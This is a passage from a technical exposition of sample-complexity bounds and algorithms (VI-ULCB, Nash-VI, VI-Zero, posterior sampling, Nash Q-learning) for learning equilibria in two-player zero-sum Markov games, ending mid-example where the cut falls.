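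However, checking that a pair of strategies is close to equilibrium takes far fewer episodes than estimating every entry of the payoff matrix. Consider a game with one state, one step and random payoffs, and a proposed mixed strategy for each player. To check whether the max-player could gain by deviating, the learner needs the average payoff of each of the A rows against the min-player's strategy. To check the min-player, it needs the average payoff of each of the B columns against the max-player's strategy. It can estimate a row's average to within ε by playing that row about 1/ε² times while drawing columns from the min-player's strategy, however many columns there are. With 100 actions per player, the learner estimates 200 averages instead of 10,000 entries.

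Although finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one, both take the same order of episodes in a one-step game. Bai and Jin adapt mirror descent, in which each player gradually shifts probability toward actions that have done well. Each player observes only the payoff of the action it took. It divides that payoff by the probability of choosing that action and records zero for every other action, which gives an estimate for all its actions that is correct on average. The max-player therefore tracks A quantities in each state, and the min-player tracks B. Up to logarithmic factors, S(A + B)/ε² episodes are enough, which matches the lower bound for H = 1.

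In longer games, the payoffs at step 1 depend on how both players will act later, and those later policies keep changing during training. Bai and Jin therefore lacked unbiased estimates of these payoffs and left open whether the number of episodes can scale with A + B. Nash V-learning has since achieved this scaling in games of any length, though with a higher power of H than the lower bound.

The ratio of AB to A + B depends mainly on the smaller action count, since it lies between min(A, B)/2 and min(A, B). If one player has 1,000 actions and the other has 2, the product is only about twice the sum. If both have 1,000, it is 500 times the sum.

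### When the reward arrives after the data

A learner that gathers all its data before it knows the reward needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the product AB. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* for discounted games with a simulator. These games have no last step. The reward after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. Their lower bound is of order S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) simulator calls if the learner knows the reward while sampling, and SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) if it learns the reward only afterwards. Both bounds also contain a factor of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability.

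An exaggerated example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the learner has finished sampling and then receives a reward function that produces these payoffs in some state:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second row | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.9 |

The bottom right payoff depends on a transition probability that the learner has barely sampled. If the payoff is 0.4, both players should always choose their second action. If it is 0.9, the max-player should mix its rows evenly and the min-player should choose the first column with probability 7/8. The learner can't tell which is right, but under another reward function this might not matter. If the first column's payoff were 0.1 in both rows, the min-player would always choose that column, whether the uncertain payoff was 0.4 or 0.9. A learner that knows the reward function in advance can take fewer samples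 of such action pairs, but a learner that doesn't know it can't identify them.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a proof by constructing games in which nearly any action pair could determine the equilibrium. Each action pair in a decision state leads to its own waiting state. The game stays there with a probability p close to γ, and otherwise moves permanently to a state with zero reward. They compare a base game with many altered games, each of which slightly lowers p for one action pair in one decision state. Each altered game has a matching reward function that makes the altered pair the only equilibrium at its state. Under the same reward function in the base game, it would be a mistake for the players to settle on that pair.

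If a learner samples the pair fewer than about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) times, up to a factor of log(1/δ), its data is almost as likely in the altered game as in the base game. It will then give the base game's answer in the altered game more often than its permitted failure rate allows. This threshold is the H³/ε² of the two-state pieces with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. It arises in the same way, because play leaves the waiting state with a probability of about 1 − γ and the difference to detect is of order (1 − γ)²ε. Since the reward could single out almost any pair, the learner has to sample nearly all of them this often. Most states in this family are waiting states or the zero-reward states they lead to, and all of these have only one available action pair. The SAB in the bound is therefore best read as the number of combinations of state and action pair.

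The two bounds coincide when B = 1, so earlier work on single learners had no reason to distinguish them. In games, the distinction affects any method that explores without using the reward, such as Bai and Jin's procedure, which visits target states one by one. The theorem is for discounted games, but the argument doesn't seem to rely on discounting, so the sample complexity of these methods probably has a factor of AB in episodic games too. In return, the learner can reuse its data if the reward function changes.

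### The bound for simulator calls

For episodic games with a simulator, the lower bound is of order H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² calls. Chen and colleagues state that with fewer calls than a small constant times this number, any method has at least a 1/4 chance of outputting policies with a gap above ε in some game of the family. Their theorem covers every ε up to a constant fraction of H. Li and colleagues prove the bound through the reduction to one player, and their algorithm Q-FTRL matches it up to logarithmic factors.

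The two-state pieces contain about HSA/2 combinations of step, live state and action, and each combination needs on the order of H³/ε² tests. A simulator call performs one test, so the total is on the order of H⁴SA/ε² calls. An episode performs up to H tests, so the same number of tests takes at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes.

Some games that are hard to learn from episodes are easier with a simulator. In the game with one secret combination, a simulator call tosses the relevant coin without running an episode, so about H³SA/ε² calls are enough. Ordinary episodes waste few steps in the two-state pieces, so these pieces give the stronger simulator bound, and a simulator saves almost no samples on them. Random starts and a low risk of falling already let the learner reach every state it needs, so the episode bound does not account for the difficulty of reaching a state.

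The lower bound on episodes still needs a separate proof. Chen and colleagues require the simulator learner's gap to be small at the worst starting state, so their lower bound could in principle fail when the gap only has to be small at s₁.

### What a worst-case bound leaves open about one game

The lower bounds only show that no algorithm can use fewer episodes and still do well on every game in a family. They don't give a minimum number of episodes for a single game, such as Go, because an algorithm that always outputs that game's equilibrium needs no episodes, though it fails on other games.

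The hard family also changes with the target accuracy. Chen and colleagues make ε₀ smaller as K grows, so that the differences between actions stay just too small to detect. In a fixed game those differences don't shrink. For example, in the two-state game with H = 10 and risks of 0.090, 0.095 and 0.100, a learner that has tested each action a few hundred thousand times at each step will almost certainly know the best actions and have zero shortfall. Reaching an ε a hundred times smaller then requires no more episodes, although the formula H³SA/ε² grows by a factor of ten thousand.

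Games with mixed equilibria often need more samples, because the equilibrium probabilities change continuously with the payoffs. In state y of the earlier two-step game, the max-player should choose the first row with probability 1/4. If it uses 1/4 + d instead, with d small and positive, its guaranteed payoff drops by d/3. When the payoffs depend on unknown transition probabilities, a learner that solves the game estimated from n samples gets the row probability wrong by an amount of order 1/√n. Its guaranteed payoff falls short by the same order, so it needs about 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the optimum, even though the game stays fixed.

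The constants also limit what the bound establishes about actual episode counts. For a two-state piece with H = 10, A = 10 and a target of ε = 0.02, H³A/ε² is 25 million. With the constants in the proof by Chen and colleagues, the bound guarantees only that 37 episodes are too few to bring the expected shortfall below 0.02 in every game of the family. They do not try to optimise those constants, and the true requirement is surely much higher.

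## Optimistic value iteration on an estimated model

A learner can come close to the lower bound by estimating the game's transition probabilities from play and running backward induction on the estimates. The best algorithm covered here, Nash-VI, finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in Õ(H³SAB/ε²) episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is at most min(A, B) times the lower bound of order H³S(A + B)/ε².

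### Estimating the game while exploring it

The learner tracks Nₕ(s, a, b), the number of times the players have chosen actions a and b in state s at step h, and Nₕ(s, a, b, s′), the number of those times that the next state was s′. Dividing the second count by the first gives an estimate P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a, b) of the transition probability. Before each episode, the learner computes a policy from these estimates, working backward from step H to step 1. It then plays one episode with that policy and adds the H new transitions to the counts.

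A learner that played the equilibrium of the estimated game might never correct a bad estimate. If an action happened to lead to bad states in its first few tries, the player might never choose it again. The usual remedy for a single learner is optimism, which means adding a bonus to each estimated Q-value, large enough that the sum is very likely above the true value, and picking the action with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action, so if the action is worse than its optimistic estimate, other actions eventually have higher sums.

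With two players, optimism means a high estimate for one and a low estimate for the other. VI-ULCB, the algorithm that Bai and Jin introduced in 2020, therefore keeps an upper estimate Q⁺ for the max-player and a lower estimate Q⁻ for the min-player:

Q⁺ₕ(s, a, b) = min{ rₕ(s, a, b) + Ê[V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′)] + β, H }

Q⁻ₕ(s, a, b) = max{ rₕ(s, a, b) + Ê[V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′)] − β, 0 }

Here Ê is the average over next states drawn from the estimated distribution P̂ₕ(· | s, a, b), and β is the bonus. For an action pair the players have never tried, the two estimates are H and 0.

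Which of the max-player's rows has the highest upper estimate depends on the min-player's column, so Bai and Jin choose both players' strategies together. In each state, they look for a mixed strategy μ for the max-player and a mixed strategy ν for the min-player such that μ is a best response to ν when the payoffs are Q⁺, and ν is a best response to μ when the payoffs are Q⁻. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game in which each player has its own payoff table. V⁺ and V⁻ are the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ when the players draw their actions from μ and ν.

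State y of the earlier two-step game shows how this leads to exploration. Suppose the learner has tried every action pair there except the bottom right one, whose true payoff is 1/3. Leave out the bonuses on the other pairs, and set the missing estimates to the highest and lowest payoffs that one step allows:

| Upper estimate, lower estimate | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
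| Second row | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In every equilibrium of these two tables, the max-player chooses the second row, and the min-player chooses the second column at least half the time. Both players favor the untried pair because its payoff is 1 in the max-player's table and 0 in the min-player's. The learner therefore soon observes its true payoff, 1/3. The two tables then agree, and the players switch to the correct equilibrium, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4.

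### Why the distance between the estimates bounds the Nash gap

Let μ and ν be the policies for the current episode. With high probability, the following holds in every episode, at every state and step:

V⁺ₕ(s) ≥ Vₕ(s; †, ν) ≥ Vₕ(s; μ, †) ≥ V⁻ₕ(s)

At the starting state, the two middle quantities differ by the Nash gap, so the gap is at most V⁺₁(s₁) − V⁻₁(s₁). The learner can compute this bound without playing against a best-responding opponent.

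The proof is by backward induction from the last step. Suppose that at step h every entry of Q⁺ is at least the true Q-value for a max-player who best-responds to ν. Since μ is a best response to ν in the table Q⁺, no strategy earns more than V⁺ₕ(s) against ν in that table. The true entries are no larger, so a best response to ν in the true game can't earn more than V⁺ₕ(s) either. This gives the first inequality at step h.

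At step h − 1, the upper estimate averages V⁺ₕ over the estimated distribution of next states. V⁺ₕ is a valid upper bound, but the estimated distribution may give too little weight to the states where the value is large. The bonus must be large enough to offset this sampling error. The argument for the lower estimate is the same with the signs reversed.

Averaging a function of the next state over t samples gives an error of order H/√t if the function is fixed in advance and takes values between 0 and H. But the function here is the value of a best response to ν, and ν depends on the same data as the estimate. Bai and Jin therefore make the bonus large enough for any function with values between 0 and H, which requires a β of order √(H²S/t), up to a logarithmic factor. The extra √S arises because the estimated distribution has up to S entries, and their errors all add up for the worst function.

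Adding up the bonuses gives the number of episodes needed. The distance V⁺ − V⁻ at the start is at most on the order of the expected sum of the bonuses during the episode. Each bonus is proportional to 1/√t, and the 1/√t terms add up to about 2√n over n tries. K episodes contain KH tries, spread over HSAB combinations of step, state and action pair. The sum of all the 1/√t terms is largest when the tries are spread evenly, and it is then of order H√(SABK). Multiplying by √(H²S) gives H²S√(ABK), so the average distance per episode is of order H²S√(AB/K). It falls to ε after Õ(H⁴S²AB/ε²) episodes.

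A turn-based game has at most max(A, B) action pairs per state, and Bai and Jin get a bound of Õ(H⁴S²(A + B)/ε²) for the same algorithm. Finding the equilibrium also becomes trivial, because the player to move takes the largest or smallest entry in a list.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

When both players have more than one action to choose from, VI-ULCB may need a great deal of computation because it must find a Nash equilibrium for two different payoff tables. A linear program can solve a zero-sum matrix game, which has only one table, but the two-table problem is PPAD-complete, and researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds a solution quickly in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

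*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* avoids the problem by replacing the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A CCE is a single distribution π over action pairs, so the players' actions may depend on each other. For the tables Q⁺ and Q⁻ in a given state, it has to satisfy

E[Q⁺(a, b)] ≥ E[Q⁺(a*, b)] for every fixed row a*

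E[Q⁻(a, b)] ≤ E[Q⁻(a, b*)] for every fixed column b*

with (a, b) drawn from π in all four averages. The first line means that the max-player can't gain by committing to one row in advance while the min-player's column still comes from π. The second line is the same condition for the min-player.

Suppose the learner knows that two action pairs pay 1/2 but has never tried the other two:

| Upper estimate, lower estimate | First column | Second column |
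|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Second row | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the players share a coin flip and both take their first action on heads and their second on tails. The upper estimate averages 1 and would fall to 3/4 if the max-player committed to either row. The lower estimate averages 0 and would rise to 1/4 if the min-player committed to either column. The shared coin is therefore a CCE, and the players reach an untried pair every time they use it. With separate coins, they would reach an untried pair only half the time.

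A linear program can find a CCE because the unknowns are the AB probabilities in π, and both conditions are linear in them. There are A + B inequalities, plus the requirement that the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. A solution always exists, since every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities. A Nash equilibrium must also be a product of two independent strategies, which makes the problem of finding one nonlinear. Computing CCEs still takes considerable work, because the learner solves a linear program for each state at each step before every episode. With 10 steps and 100 states, that is 1,000 programs per episode.

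A CCE is enough because the proof for VI-ULCB never uses the players' independence. The proof requires V⁺ to be at least the expected payoff of any row against ν in the table Q⁺. The first CCE inequality guarantees this if ν is the marginal distribution of the min-player's action under π. The second inequality gives the corresponding bound for μ and V⁻. So V⁺ − V⁻ still bounds the Nash gap of the two marginal policies, which the players can use separately after training.

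During training they have to draw their actions jointly from π, because V⁺ and V⁻ are averages over π. Self-play makes this possible.

As learning proceeds, Q⁺ and Q⁻ approach each other. Liu and colleagues prove that when they are equal, the marginals of any CCE form an exact Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Let v be the value of that game. The average payoff under π is at least the highest payoff of any row against ν, which is at least v. It is at most the lowest payoff of any column against μ, which is at most v. All three payoffs therefore equal v.

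The first algorithm to use this idea, OMVI-SM, was built for games with too many states for a table. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and its regret of Õ(√(d³H³T)) doesn't depend on the number of states. In a tabular game, each combination of a state and the two players' actions needs its own feature, so d = SAB. Liu and colleagues list the resulting bound as Õ(H⁴S³A³B³/ε²) episodes, which is much worse than the bound for VI-ULCB.

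OMVI-SM also has the problem that a small change in its estimates can cause a large change in the CCE and the resulting values. Suppose the max-player has two rows and the min-player only one column, with upper estimates of 0.500 and 0.501 and lower estimates of 0.4 and 0. The max-player takes the second row, so V⁻ is 0. If the second upper estimate drops to 0.499, the max-player takes the first row and V⁻ jumps to 0.4. Such jumps break the standard argument for bounding the sampling error of all possible value estimates at once. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* restores the bound by rounding the estimates to a grid before solving for the CCE.

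### How Nash-VI gets by with smaller bonuses

Nash-VI, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same loop as VI-ULCB, with a CCE in place of the Nash equilibrium. Its main innovation is a second bonus, which it adds to Q⁺ and subtracts from Q⁻ along with β:

γ = (c/H) · Ê[V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) − V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′)]

where c is a constant. This bonus is large when the learner is still unsure about the states that come next.

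It helps because the value of a best response to ν can be split into two parts, the equilibrium value V* and the amount by which the best response exceeds it. V* depends only on the game and not on the data, so its sampling error is of order H/√t, without the extra √S.

The second part does depend on the data, but it is never larger than V⁺ − V⁻, which shrinks as learning proceeds. The estimated probability of each next state s′ has an error of order √(P̂(s′)/t), plus a smaller term of order 1/t. The square root is at most P̂(s′)/H + H/t, because the square root of a product of two positive numbers never exceeds their sum. Multiplying by V⁺ − V⁻, which is at most H, and adding up over S next states gives an error of order

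Ê[V⁺ − V⁻]/H + H²S/t

up to logarithms. The bonus γ covers the first term. What remains for β is of order √(H²/t) + H²S/t, and its main part no longer contains S.

Adding γ widens the distance between the estimates, but only by a constant factor. At each step, the distance carried back from the next step grows by a factor of 1 + c′/H for some constant c′, which compounds to at most e^c′ over H steps. If the coefficient of γ did not shrink with H, the distance could grow exponentially in H. The smaller β reduces the number of episodes to Õ(H⁴SAB/ε²), a factor of S fewer than VI-ULCB needs.

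Using variances in the bonus removes a factor of H from the sample complexity bound. A bonus of H/√t allows for the next state's value varying over the whole range from 0 to H. In the sharper version of Nash-VI, the main part of β has order √(σ̂²/t), where σ̂² is the estimated variance of the next state's value. The true values are unknown, so the learner uses the midpoint between V⁺ and V⁻, and γ accounts for the resulting error. The variance at a single step can be of order H², but the expected variances over the H steps of an episode can't add up to more than the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². So the average variance per step is at most of order H.

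With these variance-based bonuses, Liu and colleagues prove that Nash-VI succeeds with probability at least 1 − p once the number of episodes reaches a constant times

H³SABι/ε² + H³S²ABι²/ε

where ι = log(SABT/p). The first term is smaller than the VI-ULCB bound by a factor of HS, and it matches the lower bound in H, S and ε.

The second term is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(Sι), which is about 0.0003 with 100 states and ι around 35. At ε = 0.1, the second term is 350 times the first. If the game has 10 steps, the bound for Nash-VI is then about a third of the bound for VI-ULCB, ignoring the unspecified constants. Comparing only the leading terms would make it a thousandth. These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may differ by more or less.

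The savings also depend on the game having only two players with opposed interests. Liu and colleagues extend the algorithm to games with m players and arbitrary rewards, where different equilibria can have different values. Neither γ nor the variance-based bonus works in these games, and their bound includes a factor of H⁴S² times the product of the m players' action counts.

### The policy that Nash-VI outputs

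After each round of planning, Nash-VI compares V⁺₁(s₁) − V⁻₁(s₁) with the smallest such distance so far. It keeps the joint policy π from the episode with the smallest distance and, at the end, outputs the marginals of that policy:

μₕ(a | s) = Σ_b πₕ(a, b | s) and νₕ(b | s) = Σₐ πₕ(a, b | s)

The proof bounds the average distance by ε, and the smallest distance can't exceed the average, so the Nash gap of the output is at most ε. Each player gets a single Markov policy, which is a table of action probabilities. Unlike the general conversion from regret to a policy, this method doesn't require storing the policies of all K episodes or picking one at random.

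Since the bounds hold in all episodes at once with high probability, the learner could also stop as soon as the distance falls to ε. An easy game might then take far fewer episodes than the theorem allows. This stopping rule requires numerical values for the constants in the bonuses, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

### Why the product of the action counts remains

Nash-VI keeps a separate count and bonus for every action pair. When the players play (a, b), the bonus on (a, b′) doesn't shrink, even though the max-player has learned something about action a. The proof therefore has to spread the plays over HSAB counts, which is why the bound contains the product AB. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a model-based algorithm can replace AB with A + B.

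The factor of AB in Nash-VI's bound matters less in games with few actions. Bai and colleagues' Nash V-learning, which doesn't estimate transition probabilities, has a bound of Õ(H⁶S(A + B)/ε²). Nash-VI's leading term is smaller unless AB/(A + B) exceeds H³. In a game with 10 steps and equal action counts, that requires more than 2,000 actions per player.

### Exploring without a reward

Some learners need to solve several games that have the same transitions but different rewards, such as a robot that has several tasks in one building. VI-Zero, also from Liu and colleagues, collects one set of data for all of them. During exploration it sets every reward to zero and keeps only an upper estimate:

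Q̃ₕ(s, a, b) = min{ Ê[Ṽₕ₊₁(s′)] + β, H }

Ṽₕ(s) is the largest entry of Q̃ₕ(s, ·, ·), and the two players cooperate by choosing that action pair. With no rewards, the estimate consists only of bonuses, so Ṽ₁(s₁) measures how much uncertainty the players could still meet in one episode. Their actions always lead them toward the greatest uncertainty. At the end, VI-Zero outputs the estimated transition probabilities from the episode with the smallest Ṽ₁(s₁).

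Once the rewards are available, the learner finds an equilibrium of each estimated game by ordinary backward induction, without bonuses. To be within ε of equilibrium in all N games, VI-Zero needs Õ(H⁴SAB log N/ε²) episodes, plus a second term of the same form as for Nash-VI. This number grows very slowly with N, which appears only inside the logarithm ι = log(NSABT/p). In the earlier example, going from one game to a thousand raises ι from about 35 to about 42. The guarantee requires the N reward functions to be fixed independently of the data.

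VI-Zero has an extra factor of H in its leading term because it can't use bonuses based on the variance of the next state's value. That variance depends on the rewards, which aren't available during exploration. Running Nash-VI separately for each of N games multiplies the number of episodes by N, so by the leading terms VI-Zero needs fewer episodes when there are more than about H games. At an accuracy like ε = 0.1, the second term dominates both bounds, and VI-Zero may need fewer episodes even for two games. Its bound also improves on the Õ(H⁵S²AB/ε²) episodes of Bai and Jin's earlier exploration procedure.

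The factor AB is unavoidable when a method explores without rewards. Zhang and colleagues had shown this for discounted games with a simulator, and Liu and colleagues prove it for episodic games. Liu and colleagues construct a family of games in which any such method has at least a 1/4 chance of a gap of ε or more if it plays fewer than about H²SAB/ε² episodes. VI-Zero's leading term is therefore optimal in S, A, B and ε, but it exceeds this lower bound by a factor of H².

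### Posterior sampling instead of bonuses

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores through random sampling rather than bonuses. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule as data comes in. Before each episode, it draws one game from the posterior and plays an equilibrium of that game. While data is scarce, the draws vary a lot, so the learner tries many different policies. The sampled game is zero-sum with one payoff table per state, so the learner needs neither a CCE nor separate upper and lower estimates.

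Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, analyze a version in which each player draws its own game and plays its own half of the equilibrium. They bound the absolute value of the expected regret over K episodes by

37HS√(ABHK log(SABHK))

The games' transition probabilities don't depend on the step, and their rewards lie between −1 and 1. The expectation averages over games drawn from the prior, so the bound may fail for some individual games. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) had earlier pursued a frequentist guarantee, which applies to each fixed game.

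The regret in this bound is the weaker kind described earlier, which sums V* − V(μᵏ, νᵏ) over episodes instead of the Nash gaps. One player's regret is the negative of the other's, so mistakes by the two players can cancel. In one round of matching pennies, suppose the max-player always shows heads, while the min-player shows heads in odd episodes and tails in even ones. The max-player earns 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, so its average payoff is the game value, 1/2. The regret is zero over any even number of episodes, although the Nash gap is 1 in each. A small regret of this kind doesn't show that the policies are close to equilibrium, so the bound doesn't give a number of episodes sufficient to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

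The same limitation affects Yueh and colleagues' experiment. An evader and a pursuer moved around a 3-by-3 grid for 10 steps per episode, with the evader trying to stay far away and the pursuer trying to get close. Over 50 runs, the regret of a posterior-sampling evader was highest against a pursuer that knew the game and played its equilibrium policy, and lowest against one that used fictitious play, which best-responds to the opponent's past behavior. When both players used posterior sampling, the regret stayed near zero. Yueh and colleagues take this as a sign that the players were evenly matched, but two equally poor players would also be evenly matched.

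*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) bounds the Nash gap itself for one-step games. It studies a matrix game with noisy payoffs in which a single draw determines both players' strategies. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the expected sum of Nash gaps over T rounds is at most of order √T. If that equilibrium is also pure, meaning that neither player randomizes, the sum grows only as log T. Small errors in the estimated payoffs shift the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium, so they keep adding to the sum, but they don't change a pure equilibrium once the estimates are close enough.

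Abe and colleagues also find the exact coefficient of √T. If each player's equilibrium strategy is uniform over d actions, the coefficient is of order √(d log d) times the standard deviation of the noise, however many other actions the players have. So a learner can keep a separate record for each of the AB action pairs without AB appearing in the leading term. This holds for a fixed game as T goes to infinity, and the smaller terms depend on the game and can be large. The result doesn't cover games with several steps.

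### Tests on small random games

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) compares learners modeled on Nash-VI with older self-play methods on two randomly generated games. The experiments come from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022). The smaller game has 3 states, 3 actions per player and 3 steps, and the larger has 6 of each. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

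The older methods all train each player against some version of its opponent's past policies:

- Self-play trains each player against the opponent's latest policy.
- Fictitious self-play (FSP) uses the average of the opponent's past policies. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) adds a network that imitates a player's own past behavior.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) treat the policies found so far as the actions of a matrix game, solve that game, and train a new policy against the solution.

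In the first tests, all the learners were tabular, and Ding computed their Nash gaps exactly from the known rules of each game. The gap fell markedly faster for Nash-VI and a variant with an exploiter than for self-play, FSP and tabular PSRO, especially in the larger game. The exploiter is a min-player that learns to best-respond to the max-player during training.

The second set replaced the tables with neural networks. Nash-DQN is the network version of Nash-VI. Each method trained for 50,000 episodes. Ding then froze the resulting policy and trained a new opponent against it for 30,000 episodes, recording the highest smoothed reward that this opponent reached. Lower numbers mean a policy that is harder to exploit:

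| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| FSP | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| NFSP | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| PSRO | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Nash-DQN with exploiter | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Exact equilibrium policy | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row is a useful baseline because a random game need not have a value of zero and the trained opponent may miss the true best response. Relative to that row, Nash-DQN scores about 0.10 in the larger game, compared with 0.46 for NFSP and 0.65 for PSRO. In the smaller game it only slightly outperforms PSRO, with 0.12 against 0.16. With only two games and a single number per method in each, such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

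These tests support solving a matrix game in every state but provide no evidence about optimism. The learners had no bonuses and kept no separate upper and lower estimates. They explored by sometimes choosing random actions, which the tabular versions did half the time. That is enough in games this small. The larger game has 1,296 combinations of step, state and action pair, and 50,000 episodes contain 300,000 transitions, or about 230 per combination. Bonuses should matter most in games where random play rarely reaches the important states, and neither game was designed to be like that.

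## Optimistic Nash Q-learning without a model

Optimistic Nash Q-learning, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores only upper and lower Q-values and updates one entry of each table after every move. Nash-VI, by contrast, counts every transition it observes and recomputes its estimates for all states before each episode. The original Q-learning algorithm needs Õ(H⁵SAB/ε²) episodes, which is H² times the leading term for Nash-VI. Later versions remove the extra H² factor, but only once the number of samples is very large.

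### One step of learning

At the start, every entry of Q⁺ is H, every entry of Q⁻ is 0, and the joint policy π is uniform over action pairs. When play reaches state s at step h, the learner does the following:

1. Draw an action pair (a, b) from πₕ(· | s), and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add 1 to the number of times the players have chosen (a, b) in s at step h. Call the new count t.
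3. Update the upper estimate: Q⁺ₕ(s, a, b) ← (1 − αₜ) Q⁺ₕ(s, a, b) + αₜ ( r + V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ )
4. Update the lower estimate: Q⁻ₕ(s, a, b) ← (1 − αₜ) Q⁻ₕ(s, a, b) + αₜ ( r + V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′) − βₜ )
5. Replace πₕ(· | s) with a CCE of the two tables for state s.
6. Set V⁺ₕ(s) and V⁻ₕ(s) to the averages of Q⁺ₕ and Q⁻ₕ under the new πₕ.

The step size is αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t), and the bonus is βₜ = c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is the usual logarithm.

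For example, suppose H = 10, the current upper estimate is 8, the reward is 1 and V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) is 6. Without the bonus, the new target is 1 + 6 = 7. On the 5th visit the step size is 11/15, so the estimate drops to about 7.27. On the 90th visit the step size is 0.11, so the estimate drops only to 7.89.

The update uses the next state s′ only through V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) and V⁻ₕ₊₁(s′), so the learner can discard s′ afterward. The learner doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities because, over many visits, likely next states occur more often and have more influence on the average. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, each Q table has 100,000 entries, whereas Nash-VI may need up to 10 million transition counts. Nash Q-learning solves 10 linear programs per episode, one for each state it visits, while Nash-VI solves 1,000.

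The drawback is that changes in the value estimates propagate slowly. The update at step h uses the estimate for step h + 1 from before the current episode, so a change at the last step needs at least H − 1 more episodes to affect the estimate at step 1, whereas value iteration propagates it in a single backward pass.

### Why recent visits count for more

After t visits, the upper estimate is a weighted average of t targets. A step size of 1/t would weight them all equally, but Nash Q-learning uses one that favors recent targets, because the early ones used values of V⁺ₕ₊₁ that were still close to H. With H = 10 and t = 100, the last 10 visits have about two thirds of the weight, and the first 50 together have less than a thousandth.

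This also limits how much errors compound. A target affects the estimate at its own visit and, with decreasing weight, at every later one. Bai and colleagues use the fact that these weights sum to 1 + 1/H. An error in V⁺ₕ₊₁ therefore grows by at most this factor when it passes to step h. Over H steps, it grows by at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ, which is less than e.

Equal weighting gives no such limit. The first target would have weight 1 at the first visit, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on. These weights add up to about 9.8 over 10,000 visits. In the worst case, a factor of 9.8 at each of ten steps would multiply an error by about eight billion.

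However, relying on recent visits makes the estimate noisier. In the example with 100 visits, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of 18 visits. After t visits, the effective number of visits is of order t/H. The next state's value can vary between 0 and H, so the sampling error is of order H√(H/t), which equals the √(H³/t) term in the bonus.

### Why the bound is linear in S

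The bonus contains no factor of √S because the learner uses each sample only once. V⁺ₕ₊₁ is already fixed when the environment draws s′, and the learner never applies a later version of it to the same draw. Given the history, V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′) is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean of V⁺ₕ₊₁ over next states, and the errors of successive draws tend to cancel.

VI-ULCB instead reuses its old transitions each time its value estimates change, which is why its bonus needs the extra √S.

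In 2020, Bai and colleagues considered single use crucial. They argued that the known way of removing the extra factor of S from one-player value iteration couldn't work in games, where a policy has to be good against its best response. Nash-VI has since achieved linear dependence on S with value iteration by adding a second bonus, so single use is not the only way to get it.

### The game value after H⁵SAB/ε² episodes

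Bai and colleagues first prove an intermediate lemma about values. With probability at least 1 − p, V⁺ₕ(s) ≥ Vₕ*(s) ≥ V⁻ₕ(s) at every state and step in every episode, and the average of V⁺₁(s₁) − V⁻₁(s₁) over K episodes is at most of order

√(H⁵SABι/K)

This falls to ε once K is of order H⁵SABι/ε².

To see where H⁵ comes from, let Dₕ be the sum over all K episodes of V⁺ₕ − V⁻ₕ at the state that play reaches at step h. Up to constants and a smaller term for the random choice of actions,

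Dₕ ≤ (1 + 1/H) Dₕ₊₁ + HSAB + √(H³SABKι)

The first term on the right is the distance carried over from the next step. The term HSAB accounts for the first visit to each combination of a state and an action pair, when the distance can be as large as H. The last term is the sum of the bonuses, bounded as for VI-ULCB. Since the distance carried over grows by less than a factor of e over the episode, D₁ is of order H times the sum of the bonuses, or √(H⁵SABKι). Dividing by K gives the bound in the lemma.

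If the average distance between the two estimates is at most ε, then in at least one episode the distance is at most ε, and the midpoint of that episode's estimates is within ε/2 of the game's value, V*.

But this does not give the learner a safe policy. V⁺ₕ(s) averages values from earlier episodes, when the players used different policies at later steps. It may therefore be lower than the value a best response achieves against the min-player's current policy.

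For example, suppose a two-step game has no reward at the first step and always moves to a state where only the min-player has a choice. The two columns there pay 0.4 and 0.6, so the game value is 0.4. At some point in training, another visit to the first column narrows its estimates:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower estimate before the visit | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.89, 0.31 |
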